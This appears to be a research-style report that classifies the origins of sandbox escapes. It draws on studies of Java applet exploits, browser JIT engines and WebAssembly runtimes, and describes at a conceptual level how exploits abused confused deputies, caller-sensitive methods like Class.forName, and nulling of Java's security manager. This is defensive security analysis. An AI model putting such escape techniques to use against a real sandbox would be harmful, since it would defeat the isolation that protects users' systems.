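# Where Sandbox Escapes Originate: Evidence from Java, Browsers and WebAssembly

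## Sandboxes, escapes and their three possible origins

In computer security, a sandbox is an environment that runs untrusted code and limits its access to the machine's resources, such as files, network connections and memory. Web browsers sandbox the scripts in web pages, phones sandbox apps, and companies sandbox programs that AI agents write. The confined code is called the guest, and the program or machine that confines it is called the host. A sandbox escape happens when the guest does something on the host that the sandbox should have prevented, such as reading a private file or starting a program outside the sandbox.

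The fault behind an escape can lie in the sandbox's rules, in the code that enforces them, such as a compiler, or in a trusted service that the guest may call. Each kind of fault needs its own fix, so improving the compiler won't help if a rule permits too much.

### Why programs run code they do not trust

Much of the code in an application comes from someone other than its developer. ACM Queue's *Drill Bits* describes the typical third-party library as large and opaque, built by people who put features and speed ahead of security, with flaws that would cost too much to find and fix. On mainstream operating systems, a running program has the permissions of the user who started it. An attacker who takes over one library with a crafted file can therefore steal or destroy anything that user can access.

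The problem is even clearer on the web, where readers cannot inspect the program in every page before opening it. In *Java Security*, Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) traced the demand for such programs to content providers who wanted chat systems and animations in their pages, and said that casual readers should not have to worry about malicious side effects from visiting a page.

*A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* argues that a sandbox lets developers examine a relatively simple container instead of the complicated component inside it. Of the survey's 101 candidate papers from five leading security and systems conferences, 49 used the word "sandbox" and only 14 defined it clearly enough to classify. Some of those definitions described isolation and others the enforcement of a policy. The survey combines the two, with isolation as the "what" and enforcement as the "how",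 and prefers the word "encapsulation" because sandboxed components often have to cooperate with the outside to be useful. An escape can start at any of the openings that allow this cooperation.

### Java applets, JavaScript and WebAssembly

Sun Microsystems released the Java language in mid-1995 together with a browser, HotJava, and Netscape soon licensed Java for its own browser, the market leader. An applet was a small Java program that the browser downloaded with a page. It arrived as bytecode, a machine-independent form of the program, which a verifier checked before the browser ran it. Applets shared memory with the browser, so protection depended on Java's type system, which prevented a program from inventing a memory address or calling a method marked private. When an applet requested a sensitive operation from a library, the library was supposed to call the SecurityManager, an object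 that held the access rules and typically applied them by checking the chain of calls that led to the request.

A browser runs the JavaScript in web pages with a JavaScript engine (V8 in Google's Chrome). The engine relies on a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which turns guest code into machine code while the program runs. To make that code fast, the compiler removes checks that its analysis marks as unnecessary, and an error in the analysis can remove a check the sandbox depends on. As an outer barrier, Chrome runs each page in a renderer process that the operating system confines, so an attacker who defeats the engine controls that process but still has to escape from it.

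Developers compile programs written in languages such as C, C++ and Rust into WebAssembly, a compact instruction format. A WebAssembly program, or module, can address a single block of memory, its linear memory, and the runtime has to keep every access inside that block. The module starts with no access to anything else. It must import all its functionality, according to the *Security* page of Wasmtime, a runtime that other programs use to run modules outside a browser.

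According to W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface*, the core standard deliberately leaves out how a module interacts with its surroundings. The host program, or "embedder", defines this, so the rules differ from host to host. For example, according to the WebAssembly project's security page, modules in a browser are subject to the same-origin policy, which restricts how information flows between sites, while a host outside the browser might adopt the permission model of Unix-like systems.

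Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* classes anything that undermines the sandbox as a vulnerability, but not a wrongly computed value if the error stays inside the sandbox. A module can therefore corrupt all of its own memory without escaping. The same distinction helps with Java and browsers.

### Policy, mechanism and host interface

A policy error is a fault in the rules: as written or configured they permit the harmful act, and the sandbox enforces them as told. Think of a hotel where the front desk, by mistake, programs a visitor's key card to open the office as well as the bedroom. The lock works perfectly. HotJava shipped with something similar. Its default settings let applets read the user's public web folder without asking, and on Windows 95 let them write to the temporary folder, where other programs keep working files. Dean and colleagues thought the default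 should have been stricter. (What a sandbox "should have prevented" has to mean what the people running the host wanted, and not what they wrote down, or no policy error could ever count as an escape.)

In a mechanism error, the rules are right but the code that enforces them is wrong. The fault may be in the verifier, the compiler, a bounds check or a permission check. In the hotel, the card carries the right permissions but the lock opens to any card. Netscape and Sun's Java Development Kit had a sound rule that an applet could connect only to the server it came from. The code enforced this rule by comparing that server's network addresses with those of the machine the applet wanted to reach. Dean and colleagues found that the code got the target machine's addresses from a name server the attacker could control, so the attacker could make the comparison succeed.

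Memory corruption is one common form, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the object it should touch, often because it doesn't check the length of an input before copying it. HotJava contained many of these unchecked copies, and an attacker could overwrite the memory next to a buffer to make the browser run code of their choosing.

In type confusion, the runtime treats an object of one type as another, so checks tied to its type no longer protect it, even if no data is copied to the wrong place. Dean and colleagues produced it in Java by getting two parts of a program to attach different definitions to the same class name. A field that was private under one definition was then accessible under the other.

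Compilers can also miscompile a program, which means they emit machine code that does something other than what the source program says. Writing the compiler in a memory-safe language does not prevent this. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* lists a miscompilation in which compiled code for 64-bit ARM processors accessed the wrong memory address and the guest could escape. Wasmtime's developers wrote that compiler in Rust, a memory-safe language, and the error was in the code it produced, not in how it handled its own memory.

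A host interface error occurs when the guest calls a trusted service and the service does something for it that the guest may not do itself. In the hotel, this would be a porter with a master key who fetches a bag from whatever room a visitor names. Such services are hard to avoid. Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues (2010) point out in *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code* that standard libraries often have to perform low-level operations that untrusted code may not. In one release of Java 6, they counted about 1,800 native method calls, which run machine code outside Java's safety rules, across some 500 objects. In HotJava, one library call made no security check before returning the machine's environment variables, which are settings that can reveal what software is installed.

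That missing check is an error in the host interface rather than the mechanism. The mechanism is at fault when the shared permission check gives a wrong answer, and the host interface is at fault when a service never calls the check or does more than the check covered. Java's design made the omission easy, because library programmers had to remember to call the SecurityManager, and if they forgot, access went through.

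Many host interface errors follow the confused deputy pattern, in which a privileged program is tricked into using its own authority for an unprivileged caller. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, whose story of a compiler and a billing file appears below because it is hard to classify.

### The sorting rule

Real escapes often exploit several faults, and analysts who trace the same escape to different faults will classify it differently. This report classifies each escape by the earliest fault whose repair alone would have stopped it.

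Earlier work also looks at the start of the chain. *BF Software Security Concepts*, by Bojanova at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, models a vulnerability as a causal chain that begins with a bug in code or specification, continues through errors that each cause the next, and ends in one that an attacker can exploit. For example, missing input validation may lead to an arithmetic overflow, which may lead to a buffer overflow that lets the attacker run code. Fixing the bug resolves the vulnerability, while fixing a later error usually only mitigates it. MITRE, which maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses, similarly calls a weakness "primary" when it creates the conditions for another, "resultant" one.

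To illustrate the rule, suppose a company lets customers upload small programs that turn sales figures into charts. The sandbox gives these programs, the guests, no direct access to the disk, but the host offers a file-reading service. A guest passes the service a file name, the service sends the name to a permission checker, and if the checker approves, the service returns the file's contents. Guests should be able to read the sales folder but never the payroll file. In each version below, a guest obtains the payroll file.

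Suppose an administrator gives guests access to the whole finance folder, forgetting that it contains payroll as well as sales. The checker and the service both work correctly, and a narrower rule would have stopped the escape, so this is a policy error. Suppose instead that the rule names only the sales folder, but the checker compares only the first letters of folder names, so a private folder whose name starts the same way also passes. The checker needs fixing, so this is a mechanism error. In the third case, the rule and the checker are both correct, but the format of the sales files allows one file to include another. The service fetches the included file with its own rights, without consulting the checker. This is a host interface error, and the service is a confused deputy.

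The word "earliest" matters when one fault produces another. If a miscompiled memory access let the guest overwrite the host's stored copy of the rules, the service would hand over the payroll file because the altered rules allowed it. The escape would be a compiler error, even though it looks like a policy error, because nobody wrote such a rule and a correct compiler would have prevented the overwrite. Cappos and colleagues recount a real case in Java 1.4.2, where a trusted library, while rebuilding a stored calendar object, could create an object of a broader type than its programmers intended. An attacker could use the mistake to install a new security policy with full privileges. The escape counts as a host interface error because the permissive policy resulted from the library's mistake.

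The rule has two limits. First, the search for an earlier cause stops at something specific that a person could correct, such as a line of code or a configuration entry. The decision to run strangers' programs is not a defect in this sense. Second, two flaws sometimes have to combine to cause a failure, although neither caused the other. Bojanova observes in *BF Vulnerability State Model* that repairing either flaw is then enough to avert the failure. Where the two flaws breach separate barriers, as when an attacker first defeats a JavaScript engine and then gets out of the renderer process, each breach is a separate escape with its own origin.

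Some cases still fit two classes, and Hardy's is the best known. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so staff gave it a license to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing information was lost.

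Hardy thought the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the license, and had no way to specify which one it was using. On that reading, this is a host interface error. But Hardy also remarked that the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received the license. A license for the statistics file alone would have protected the billing file. Narrowing the license is therefore the earliest sufficient repair, which makes the loss a policy error. The narrower license would not have fixed the confusion between the two sources of authority, since a user could still have named the statistics file and overwritten it.

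Cases like this go under the class that the rule selects, with the other class noted beside it, and each counts once in any total. The Tymshare loss is therefore listed as a policy error, with host interface error as the second reading. This convention is a little arbitrary, but it keeps the doubtful cases visible, so a reader who agrees with Hardy can reclassify them and see whether the totals change.

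### Root causes, and what to count

Applying the rule requires more information than the public notice of a flaw provides. A root-cause analysis examines the underlying flaw that an attack exploited and, where possible, how it got into the code. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for serious flaws, began publishing such analyses for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a fix is available. The template that Stone (2020) described covers the class of bug, its details, the method of exploitation, related bugs, guesses at how the attackers found the bug, and changes that might remove the whole class. The work is slow, and Project Zero had finished analyses for 8 of the 20 zero-days it tracked for 2019.

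Stone (2022) reported that 18 zero-days had become known that year by mid-June, and that at least nine were variants of flaws vendors had already patched. In a Windows case and a Chromium case, the earlier patch blocked the sample exploit's path but left the flaw in place, so attackers reached it by another route. Under the sorting rule, closing one path therefore does not count as repairing a defect.

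Most public records contain less information about a flaw's origin. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* acknowledges that nobody currently maps flaws to their causes accurately at scale. The descriptions attached to CVEs, the public identifiers of flaws, often give the result, such as "gain privileges", rather than the cause, such as a missing authentication step. All three origins can lead to gained privileges, so that description alone doesn't identify the origin.

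Even if every cause were known, the ranking of origins would depend on whether we count flaws, exploits or attacks. The number of known flaws depends on where researchers looked as well as on how many flaws exist. There are fewer exploits than flaws, because someone has to think a flaw is worth the effort of turning into a working attack. The number of attacks depends on which exploits criminals and spies adopt, and one exploit may be used thousands of times. The figures in this table are invented.

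| Origin | Known flaws | Published exploits | Observed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism error | 30 | 3 | 40 |
| Host interface error | 8 | 6 | 60 |
| Policy error | 2 | 1 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 1,000 |

In the table, mechanism errors account for most of the flaws, host interface errors for most of the exploits, and a single policy error for nearly all the attacks. These results don't conflict. An exploit for memory corruption tends to need adjusting for each software version and may crash its target, whereas one that relies on a bad rule works wherever the rule is in force, so attackers have a reason to keep using it. The flaw column is more useful for deciding which code to audit, and the attack column for deciding what to fix this week.

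Another weakness of attack counts is that they include only attacks that were detected and disclosed. Google (2023) warned that the yearly number of zero-days seen in real attacks can rise because defenders improved, for instance by fixing flaws faster so that attackers need more of them, or by disclosing more of what they find. It can also rise because flaws became easier to exploit.

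## Java exploits taken apart: the 2016 study

Java is a good test of the sorting rule because researchers have collected exploits for its sandbox, run them and broken them down into steps. Holzinger, Triller and colleagues did this in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), starting with 87 public exploits and ending with 61 that were distinct and worked. More than a third of the 61 got a trusted library class to make a call on their behalf. This was useful because of how Java decided what an applet could do.

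### How Java limited an applet

The design described here dates from Java 1.2, which is later than the versions Dean and colleagues attacked. A Java program consists of classes. A class groups data, held in fields, with methods, the procedures that work on the data. A component called a class loader brings each class into the running program. The bootstrap class loader brings in the system classes, which make up the Java Class Library, the standard code that ships with Java. A different loader brings in an applet's classes.

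When Java defines a class, it assigns the class to a protection domain, which carries a set of permissions. System classes get every permission, while an applet's classes get very few, such as permission to connect to the server the applet came from.

The security manager checks sensitive requests by stack inspection. Java goes through the call stack, the list of methods currently in progress, and looks up the permissions of each method's class. If any class lacks the required permission, Java refuses the operation. An applet therefore cannot get around this check by having a system class open a file for it, because the applet is still on the stack.

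Applied strictly, this rule would break a lot of harmless code. *Twenty years of Escaping the Java Sandbox* (Eauvidoum and disk noise, 2021) gives the example of a library method that handles network data and has to know what kind of processor it is running on. Reading that setting requires a permission applets don't have, so the method would fail for every applet. Java avoids this with a method called doPrivileged. When a system class wraps the sensitive step in a doPrivileged call, the inspection stops at that class instead of continuing to its callers. In effect, the programmer of the system class vouches that no caller, however hostile, can misuse the step.

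Some system classes are too dangerous for applets to use, such as sun.misc.Unsafe, which manipulates memory directly. Java keeps these classes in restricted packages, and class loaders are supposed to refuse them to untrusted code. Holzinger and colleagues counted four restricted packages in the first release of Java 7 and 47 in the Java 8 release that was current in 2016. Access is checked mostly when a class is loaded, so an applet that has somehow obtained an object of a restricted class can use it without further checks.

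The security manager is a Java object, and a private field named "security" in the class java.lang.System holds the reference to it. Java programs may run without a manager, in which case the field is empty (null). To save time, library code skips the permission check when the field is null. A guest that can set the field to null can therefore switch off every permission check in the library. It can then read files, open connections and start programs with the rights of the user who started Java, without having to defeat stack inspection, which Java no longer performs.

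Two rules of the language protect the field. Information hiding bars code outside a class from accessing its private fields, and type safety rules out the type confusion that Dean and colleagues used to access private fields. In *A systematic analysis and hardening of the Java security architecture*, Holzinger (2019) counts weak information hiding as one of two major design flaws in Java, because the security of the whole platform depends on individual variables in system classes.

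### From 87 exploits to 61

Of the 87 exploits, 52 came from Security Explorations, a Polish security company, and 22 from Metasploit, a framework of ready-made attacks. The rest came from three other online collections. Sixty-four exploits targeted Oracle's version of Java, 22 targeted IBM's and one targeted Apple's.

The researchers ran every exploit in an isolated environment. If an exploit was meant to break the whole sandbox, their test program installed Java's default security manager, ran the exploit and then checked whether the manager had become null. They tested the others by hand. They discarded exploits they could not get to work, cut the rest down to the lines the attack needed, and merged those that did the same thing in the same way. Of the 61 that remained, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two made the machine or program unavailable.

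The researchers then split each exploit into primitives, which are steps described by what they achieve. For example, two exploits can share the primitive "load arbitrary classes" but carry it out through quite different flaws in the library. They identified 27 attacker primitives, which exist only because of a flaw, and 10 helper primitives, which are ordinary Java features that make a flaw more useful to an attacker. They call a particular set of primitives an attack vector. Three analysts reviewed all the descriptions, but the researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth for where one primitive ends and the next begins.

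Describing exploits this way shows which parts an attacker can swap. If Oracle fixes one method of loading arbitrary classes, an attacker who has another can substitute it and leave the rest of the exploit unchanged. Incomplete patches make reuse even easier. The exploit for CVE-2013-5838, written for Java 7 update 25, still worked with minor changes on Java 8 update 74, which fits the pattern of incompletely fixed flaws that Stone found among zero-days.

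### Nine weaknesses

The researchers grouped the primitives into nine weaknesses, each used by at least a tenth of the exploits. Several of these weaknesses involve reflection, which lets a running Java program look up classes, methods and fields by name and use them. Method handles are a newer counterpart to reflection. Serialization turns an object into stored data, and deserialization rebuilds the object from that data.

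| Weakness | What the exploit did | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized use of restricted classes | Used a class from a restricted package | 32 |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | Obtained classes that the loaders should have refused | 31 |
| Unauthorized definition of privileged classes | Created its own class with all permissions | 31 |
| Reflective access to methods and fields | Reached private parts of other classes | 28 |
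| Confused deputies | Got a system class to make a call for it | 22 |
| Caller sensitivity | Used a method that treats some direct callers better than others | 22 |
| Method handles | Used method handles to get at classes or their members | 21 |
| Serialization and type confusion | Rebuilt an object in a forbidden state, or passed off one type as another | 9 |
| Privileged code execution | Ran code that passes every permission check | 7 |

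The column adds up to far more than 61 because a typical exploit used several weaknesses. The top three rows are mostly steps in the same attack, in which an exploit loads a restricted class and uses it to define its own class with all permissions, which then disables the security manager. Of the 31 exploits that defined a privileged class, 22 did so through a restricted class. So these rows show what attackers wanted to reach much more than which flaw let them reach it.

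Some rows describe intended behavior rather than flaws. Caller sensitivity is intended, and eight of the 21 exploits with method handles used them in the normal way, mostly because some other flaw required it. The more serious cases exploit a design choice. Java checks access when a program creates a method handle, not when the program uses it, and determines what the program may access from a "lookup object" that represents a particular class. Twelve exploits got a system class to request the lookup object, and could then access whatever that system class could.

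Of the nine exploits in the serialization row, five relied on serialization, two on type confusion and two on both. In one of the serialization cases, CVE-2013-1489, the attacker altered a private field of a system object beforehand on an unrestricted machine, and the applet carried only the stored object. Java rebuilt the object inside the sandbox with the altered field intact.

### The argument that Java ignored

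The most common confused deputy came from an oddity in reflection. Java's Method.invoke calls a method that the program has looked up, and the program supplies the object the method should act on, followed by the arguments. In nine of the exploits, a trusted class offered a method that accepted any looked-up method from its caller and invoked it on "this", Java's word for the object whose code is running.

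A guest could hand that trusted class a static method from a completely different class, and the trusted class would call it. Static methods belong to a class as a whole and have no object to act on, so Java silently ignores the target when Method.invoke receives a static method. A programmer reviewing the trusted class would probably think it harmless, because the target is always the object itself, which seems to limit callers to the object's own methods. That reasoning is correct only for instance methods, which act on a particular object. Holzinger and colleagues place the root cause in Method.invoke, since a method that ignores one of its arguments makes this mistake easy to make.

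The mistake was also easy to copy. Security Explorations' *Security Vulnerabilities in Java SE* (2012) lists it in seven sibling classes of a statistics package that was new in Java 7.

Under stack inspection, the deputy adds no permissions. If the static method triggers an ordinary permission check, Java walks back along the stack, finds the applet and denies the request. The danger comes from caller-sensitive methods, whose behavior depends on the class that called them directly, regardless of earlier callers.

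Class.forName, which loads a class by name, is the caller-sensitive method that the exploits used most. It uses the class loader of its immediate caller. An applet's loader should refuse to load anything in a restricted package, but the bootstrap loader, which is used when a system class makes the call, refuses nothing. Class.forName is also static, so the deputy with the "this" mistake can call it and pass the restricted class back to the applet. Other caller-sensitive methods, such as Class.getDeclaredMethods, list the private members of a class and skip a permission check if the immediate caller is trusted. Thirteen of the 22 exploits also used methods of this sort to reach members they should not have been able to access.

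Even Java's own developers had trouble identifying the immediate caller. Four exploits relied on a defect in method handles. When untrusted code called a system method that passed the call along, Java treated the system method as the caller. Security Explorations found this flaw shortly after Oracle's emergency patch of August 30, 2012, which had blocked the route used by some of Security Explorations' earlier exploits. The seven related flaws were still unrepaired, and the company used the new one to turn them into complete escapes again.

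All 22 exploits needed both a confused deputy and a caller-sensitive method to load a restricted class or access its methods. Holzinger and colleagues conclude that modifying or replacing methods such as Class.forName would have made all 22 infeasible. Class.forName already has an alternative version in which the programmer names the class loader explicitly. The conclusion applies to the exploits as written, and events after the August patch suggest that some exploit writers would have looked for another way in. But they would then have needed a new kind of flaw, because finding another confused deputy would not have been enough.

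Only four exploits in the study abused system classes that explicitly raised privileges through doPrivileged and then called whatever the guest supplied. More than 20 abused privileges that system classes received implicitly, just by being the immediate caller. The researchers take this as a sign that explicit elevation is easier to control, but say the question needs empirical work.

### Three kinds of attack

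The 61 exploits implement 33 attack vectors, which the researchers divided into three categories. Restricted-class attacks account for 31 exploits (51 percent) and 18 vectors. Most of these exploits load a restricted class, get access to its methods and call them to escape the sandbox.

Single-step attacks account for 46 percent (28 exploits, 13 vectors). Here one flaw is enough. The category takes in the five exploits for denial of service or information disclosure and the seven for privileged code execution. In seven more, the flaw let the guest define a fully privileged class directly. Six changed the value of a protected field, and two obtained handles to protected methods. (These groups add up to 27, so one exploit is unaccounted for.)

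The last 3 percent are information-hiding attacks, with two exploits and two vectors. One exploit combined two flaws to reach the private field that holds the security manager and set it to null. The other changed a private field that recorded whose permissions would apply to a request, so that the request ran with all permissions.

The percentages count exploits. If we count vectors instead, restricted-class attacks rise to 55 percent and single-step attacks fall to 39 percent, because many single-step exploits repeat the same idea. Redesigning restricted classes and caller-sensitive methods would affect most restricted-class attacks at once. Single-step attacks come from unrelated flaws in different components, and the researchers think they are hard to mitigate systematically.

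### What the sample overcounts and misses

Sixty percent of the original collection came from one company, Security Explorations, which limited its 2012 research to a few areas, chiefly reflection and class loaders. The company's appendix lists insecure use of a reflection or class-loading method as the cause of 34 of its 47 flaws, so it's unsurprising that reflection and class loading rank high in a study that draws on its exploits. The study doesn't report how many of the final 61 exploits came from the company.

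Repeated flaws may inflate the figures further. The researchers counted exploits separately if they used different vulnerabilities, even when the vector was the same, so they may have counted the seven sibling classes, which share one copied method, as seven exploits. If so, counting them as one would lower the share of exploits that used a confused deputy from 36 percent (22 of 61) to 29 percent (16 of 55), which is still large.

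The study describes its exploits as "found in the wild", meaning that anyone could find them online. Many were demonstrations that a researcher wrote to prove a point to a vendor. There is separate evidence that criminals used similar flaws. The attack code that surfaced in August 2012 relied on two of the flaws that Security Explorations lists, one that gave access to restricted classes and one that gave access to their methods. *Understanding Caller-Sensitive Method Vulnerabilities* (Cifuentes, Gross and Keynes, 2015) describes a spike of Java zero-day attacks in late 2012 and early 2013 and includes unguarded caller-sensitive methods among the causes. The study contains no malware counts, so it cannot show how often attackers used each kind of flaw.

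The sample almost certainly undercounts memory corruption. Security Explorations treated it as a last resort because such exploits are less reliable. The selection procedure also tends to add to the undercount, because the researchers removed whatever they could not run, and an exploit that depends on one exact version of Java is more likely to fail in another laboratory. They do not say how many of the 26 missing exploits failed and how many were duplicates.

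The automatic test checked whether the security manager was null, but an exploit that runs machine code directly doesn't need to make it null. Such exploits could have stayed in the study only by passing the manual tests. None of the 27 attacker primitives describes a buffer overflow, although Eauvidoum and disk noise mention that a researcher had explained in 2011 how to exploit two buffer overflows in Java. Both have CVE numbers from the period the study covers.

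The study's exploits that have CVE numbers span 2003 to 2013. Eauvidoum and disk noise describe several later escapes, including an integer overflow from 2015 and type confusion flaws from 2017 and 2018. Browser makers began to disable Java by default in 2014, and research on the sandbox seems to have declined as a result. The study is therefore a good record of Java when its security problems were at their worst, but it offers little evidence about the flaws that remained after Oracle cleaned up the library.

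The researchers published their documentation of the exploits but said on Paderborn University's blog that they would not release the exploits themselves. This is a sensible precaution, but anyone who wants to repeat the tests has to collect the samples again.

### Removing the shortcuts

In *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation* (2017), Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues tried to fix the part of the problem that caller-sensitive methods cause. They focused on what they call shortcuts, which are permission checks that a method performs only under certain conditions, typically only if its immediate caller is not a system class. Programmers introduced shortcuts because walking the whole stack is slow and because shortcuts saved library developers from raising privileges explicitly.

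The paper's main criticism of shortcuts is that they make routine maintenance hazardous. Suppose a library method opens files and skips the permission check for callers inside the library. Later, another programmer adds a harmless-looking convenience method that puts a slash in front of a file name and passes it on. An applet that calls the convenience method can then open any file, because the immediate caller of the file-opening method is a trusted class. One method in Java 7 counted positions on the call stack to find its caller, and a comment in a related class warned programmers not to refactor the code.

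The researchers worked on OpenJDK 8, the open-source version of Java. They searched its library for methods that retrieve information about the call stack and found 86. On reading these, they found a shortcut in 35. They removed the shortcut from 32 and deleted another method that was obsolete. They had to leave the last two unchanged because the permission check depends on them and would have called itself endlessly without the shortcut.

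Removing the shortcuts would have broken the library, because system classes that relied on them would fail whenever an applet was on the stack. The researchers therefore wrapped calls to the changed methods in doPrivileged, using a tool for 1,399 calls and adapting three more by hand. Privileges still rise in the same places, but each place is now marked in the code, so a reviewer or an analysis program can find it. If somebody later adds a careless convenience method, it won't have this wrapper, so stack inspection will find the applet and the permission check will fail.

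Speed had been one reason for the shortcuts, so the researchers measured it. They ran 12 programs from DaCapo, a standard set of Java benchmarks, 250 times each after 750 warm-up runs. With the security manager on, the modified library was on average 0.08 percent slower, and results for individual programs ranged from 3 percent faster to 1 percent slower. In separate tests of individual methods, the average call time rose from 3.80 to 6.18 microseconds. This increase disappears in a real program because doPrivileged also stops the stack walk early, saving time much as a shortcut does.

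The evidence for better security is weaker. The researchers examined 48 exploits from Security Explorations, found at least four that depended on shortcuts, and confirmed that the modified library blocked those four. Four of 48 is a much smaller share than 22 of 61. Shortcuts are only one kind of caller sensitivity, and the paper excludes methods that use the immediate caller's class loader to load classes. Class.forName, which the 2016 exploits used most, appears to be one of those methods. The 22 therefore applies to a broader reform than the one the researchers built and tested.

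The four cases show that the problem was hard to fix. Security Explorations reported three of them to the vendor, but the vendor's fix still let an attacker reach shortcuts and other caller-sensitive methods. Security Explorations then got three of the four exploits working again with slight changes.

The change does not fix existing confused deputies. The tool wrapped every direct call it found, so a careless convenience method already in the library would remain vulnerable, with its privilege now explicit. The researchers recommend that security-trained developers review all 1,399 wrapped calls one by one, which is a substantial job. They reported their findings to Oracle's security team, which was considering the change.

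Some older applications would also need new entries in their security policies, which could replace one fault with another. An application that used a shortcut to list the private fields of its own classes would now need the accessDeclaredMembers permission. Java has no narrower version of this permission, so it covers all classes, including system classes. The researchers consider the danger small because the permission lets code look up a private field but not read or change it. They still recommend redesigning the standard permissions so that an administrator could grant reflection as precisely as file access.

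In *A Systematic Hardening of Java's Information Hiding*, Holzinger and Boden (2021) addressed the other design flaw by strengthening the protection of private members. Their changes blocked 84 percent of the information-hiding attacks in a large sample and reduced speed by less than 2 percent on average. The 84 percent figure must rest on a wider definition of information hiding than the 2016 study used, because that study's category of the same name held only two exploits.

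### Which origin?

The study didn't set out to sort exploits by origin, but its totals allow a rough count under the sorting rule.

| Origin | Exploits | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Host interface error | 34 | 22 with confused deputies, 5 with serialization alone, 4 with explicit elevation, 3 disclosing information |
| Mechanism error | 7 | 4 with type confusion, 3 with trusted method chains |
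| Policy error | 0 | |
| Cannot be determined | 20 | |

The 22 exploits with confused deputies are host interface errors whether the fault lies in the deputy or in the caller-sensitive method behind it, because both are library services. They could arguably be called mechanism errors if the check on the immediate caller counts as part of Java's permission check. That argument is strongest for the four exploits in which Java identified the wrong caller.

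Trusted method chains are another doubtful case. In these attacks, the guest arranges for a new thread, a separate line of execution with its own call stack, to run the guest's code through trusted classes only. Stack inspection finds no class without permission, so it allows the operation. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that Java should place the class that started the thread at the beginning of the new stack. This would correct the inspection itself, so the three exploits go under mechanism error. The second reading is host interface error, because the trusted class that ran the code could also be at fault.

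The zero for policy errors means very little, because the tests used Java's default security manager and so couldn't show what happens when developers configure the sandbox badly. Some of the host interface errors could also be classed as policy errors. The list of restricted packages is a setting in a configuration file, and the statistics package with the seven sibling flaws was not on it. Adding one line would have kept applets away from those classes. Under the rule, the faulty method still comes first, because nothing in the package needed restricting until someone wrote that method.

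The published totals don't give enough detail to classify the remaining 20 exploits. Some are clearly host interface errors, such as one that used a trusted class with a public method for loading any class, but others could belong to any group. Even if all 20 were mechanism errors, host interface errors would still outnumber them 34 to 27. The groups may overlap, however. If every serialization and type confusion exploit also used a confused deputy, the 34 could fall to as few as 25, and the lead would no longer be certain.

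Counting the seven sibling flaws as one would remove up to six exploits from the host interface errors. The study also missed an unknown number of memory corruption exploits, most of which would count as mechanism errors.

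## Java flaws reported compared with Java attacks observed

The 2016 study did not count attacks, but *Java Every-Days* (Gorenc and Spelman, 2013) had already tried to measure both flaws and attacks. Gorenc and Spelman worked for the Zero Day Initiative, an HP program that bought unpublished flaws from researchers and reported them to vendors. They traced the root causes of more than 120 Java flaws and sorted 52,000 malware files by the flaw each one exploited. Type confusion was the seventh most common kind of flaw, but more than half of the malware files exploited it.

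### The flaws

The sample contained every Java flaw the program had bought, plus those used in major penetration-testing tools and exploit kits. An exploit kit is software that criminals install on a website to try several exploits on each visitor. Oracle had patched most of the sampled flaws between 2011 and 2013, and six were still unpatched. The sample covers roughly half of the more than 250 remotely exploitable Java flaws that Oracle patched in that period.

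Gorenc and Spelman labeled about half of the flaws as sandbox bypasses, separate from memory corruption, and divided the bypasses into three groups. In unsafe reflection, a library class passes unchecked data from the guest to Java's reflection functions, which gives the guest access to functions normally closed to it. In a least privilege violation, the guest abuses a doPrivileged block to run code with more permissions than the library's programmers intended. The type confusion group covers flaws that confuse Java's type system or get around its built-in checks, for example through deserialization.

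Unsafe reflection made up about 60 percent of the bypasses, or roughly 30 percent of all the flaws. This category largely overlaps with the confused deputies in the 2016 study, so the most common kind of flaw was mostly an error in the host interface.

The "unsafe reflection" label is imprecise, however. Gorenc and Spelman use CVE-2013-2436 as their example, but its cause was a missing type check. When a program attached an object to a method handle, Java did not verify that the object had the required type. Oracle's patch added that check. An analyst could reasonably have filed this flaw under type confusion, so the line between the most common class and the seventh is partly a matter of judgment.

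Most of the other flaws in the sample were memory corruption, much of it in native code. The worst component was Java 2D, which handles fonts and images. Its flaws had an average severity score of 9.43 out of 10, and about a dozen of them occurred while Java was reading a font file.

CVE-2013-0809 shows how such a flaw arises. To reserve memory for an image, a native function multiplied the image's width, height and number of color channels by the size of each value. With large enough numbers, the product exceeded what a 32-bit integer can hold and wrapped around to a small value. The function then reserved too little memory, and a later copy wrote past the end of it. In 2007, Sun had added macros to the same image library to guard against this mistake, but this function did not use them. Like Java's permission checks, the macros worked only where a programmer remembered to call them.

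Under the sorting rule, these flaws count as mechanism errors because a bounds check was missing or wrong. They could also be classed as host interface errors, since the image library is a service that applets call.

Trends in what researchers chose to study also influenced the ranking. The program had been receiving about five Java flaws a quarter, then received 33 in one quarter. Gorenc and Spelman attribute the increase to publicity about zero-days and to Security Explorations' work on unsafe reflection. Some researchers also studied Oracle's patches and searched nearby code for the same mistake.

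### The attacks

To measure attacks, Gorenc and Spelman ran the malware files through several antivirus engines, which labeled each file with the CVE it exploited. The number of new files per month approached 4,000 in August 2012 and passed 12,000 in January 2013. The engines labeled half of the January files with CVE-2012-1723, a type confusion flaw in HotSpot, the program that runs Java bytecode. The number of files that used another type confusion flaw, CVE-2012-0507, also rose sharply in January.

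The study also lists 15 flaws that attackers were targeting and records which appeared in exploit kits. The counts below come from that list.

| Kind of flaw | Rank among all flaws | Targeted flaws | Of these, in exploit kits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reflection | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Least privilege violation | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Heap buffer overflow | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Type confusion | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Command injection and process control | Below 7 | 2 | 1 |
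| Total | | 15 | 10 |

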